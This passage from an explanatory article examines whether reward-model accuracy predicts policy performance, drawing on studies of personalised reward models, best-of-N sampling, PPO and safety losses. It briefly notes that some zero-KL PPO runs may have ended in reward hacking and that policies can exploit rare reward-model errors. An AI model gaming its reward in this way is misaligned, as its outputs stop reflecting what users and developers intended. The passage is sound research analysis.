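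| None | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results both times, but the least accurate one, which was barely better than guessing, came a close second each time.

Ma and colleagues emphasise NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which was 0.918 for best-of-16 and 0.927 for PPO. On the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench, it was between 0.66 and 0.70. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six models, the formula gives the best one a value of 63, the next 31, then 15, 7, 3 and 1, and divides each value by a number that grows with the model's position in the predicted ranking. A perfect order totals 94.6, and the best model contributes two-thirds of that. With the best model first and the other five in reverse order, NDCG is still 0.90. A random order puts the best model first one time in six and has an average NDCG of 0.70.

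Spearman's correlation, which treats all positions in the ranking alike, was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per domain. This makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

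The PPO results are also unstable. Two of the trained policies received lower average grades than the untrained one. With the 8B Skywork model, the grade was 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two domains. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the policy was not penalised for moving away from its starting point, and some of these runs may have ended in reward hacking.

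The 1.8B model may have done so well because the benchmark differs from the task. The benchmark's pairs consist of polished responses by Gemini-3-Flash, but the reward models had to judge responses from a very small policy, where the best response might be the one that makes sense. Measuring accuracy on pairs of the small policy's own responses would test this explanation. Because all six reward models were user-blind, the experiment also can't show whether a customisation gain on the benchmark carries over to a policy.

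### Evidence from general reward models

Doubts about accuracy apply to reward models generally. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already examined whether accuracy predicts how well a policy performs after training. In later work, the answer depends largely on how engineers use the reward model.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 were strongly correlated with their performance in best-of-N sampling. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from one policy on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The Pearson correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its results on these tests was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. However, the 113 models covered a wide range of scores, whereas a customised and a shared model often differ by only a few points. The correlation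 is therefore not enough to predict which of two similar models will choose better responses.

The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low reward model scores on RewardBench 2 roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average to about 60.

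Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own setup instead of using the finished model. The same advice would apply to a company that wants to buy a customised reward model for reinforcement learning.

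*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively than a less accurate one. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. If the rewards have low variance, meaning that all the policy's responses get nearly the same score, training is slow even when the reward model is accurate.

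Suppose Ben likes short answers. His reward model scores two sentences above six paragraphs in every held-out pair, so its accuracy is 100%. But the policy always writes between five and seven paragraphs, and the reward model scores all of these between 0.50 and 0.52, so training will shorten the answers very slowly. Training would be faster with a reward model that makes some errors on the held-out pairs but scores five paragraphs at 0.8 and seven at 0.2. The accurate model could work well for a policy that sometimes writes two sentences. Razin and colleagues also prove more generally that different starting policies can need different reward models.

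Average accuracy can also hide the errors that a policy will exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic tests, which concentrate on a reward model's failures, predict a policy's performance better than average accuracy does. This is another reason to report a customised model's accuracy for the users it serves worst.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

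Customisation can also make a reward model worse at judging things that matter to everyone, which Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it separately on each user's pairs, and tested it on RewardBench before and after.

On Reddit TL;DR, safety and reasoning accuracy hardly changed. On the two datasets with simulated users, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the models became much better at predicting users' preferences, but their accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

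These are losses in the reward model's own accuracy. Dong and colleagues didn't train a policy with the customised models, so we can't infer from the 20% how often a chatbot would give unsafe answers. A KL penalty or a separate safety filter might prevent much of the harm, but a policy trained with such a reward model could also learn to exploit errors that are rare in a test set.

The experiment also does not show that customisation caused the losses. Fine-tuning on any narrow dataset can make a model forget what it learned before, and a shared model fine-tuned on the same pairs might have lost as much. That shared model is a necessary baseline for measuring both the losses and the gains due to customisation. Mixing general safety and reasoning pairs into the users' training data would show whether the losses are avoidable. They may be, since the reward model that Cheng and colleagues customised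 for business had first trained on general preferences and lost little accuracy on them.

### When accuracy is a useful first filter

Accuracy is easy to measure. Scoring 1,000 pairs takes 2,000 short computations, whereas a best-of-16 test on 1,000 prompts requires 16,000 new responses and someone to judge the chosen ones. Reinforcement learning takes far more computation, and its result depends on many settings besides the reward model. Casper and colleagues describe testing a reward model through a trained policy as expensive and noisy for this reason. Malik and colleagues say a good score on an accuracy benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for strong reinforcement learning.

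A team with twenty candidate reward models can therefore reasonably use accuracy to discard the weakest. This works best if the team plans to use best-of-N sampling and the test pairs are responses to its own users' prompts from the policy it will deploy. Accuracy is a much less reliable filter if another language model wrote the pairs, as the InternLM2 1.8B result suggests. For guided decoding, the team should at least check policy accuracy too, since several models that ranked finished summaries well did worse than the policy alone.

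If the remaining candidates are only a few points apart in accuracy, the team shouldn't use accuracy to choose between them. It can instead have the policy respond to the same new prompts using the user's customised reward model, the shared one, and one customised to somebody else. The comparison should also include the policy with the user's past choices in its prompt and no reward model. Each user then picks the response they prefer without knowing which method produced it.
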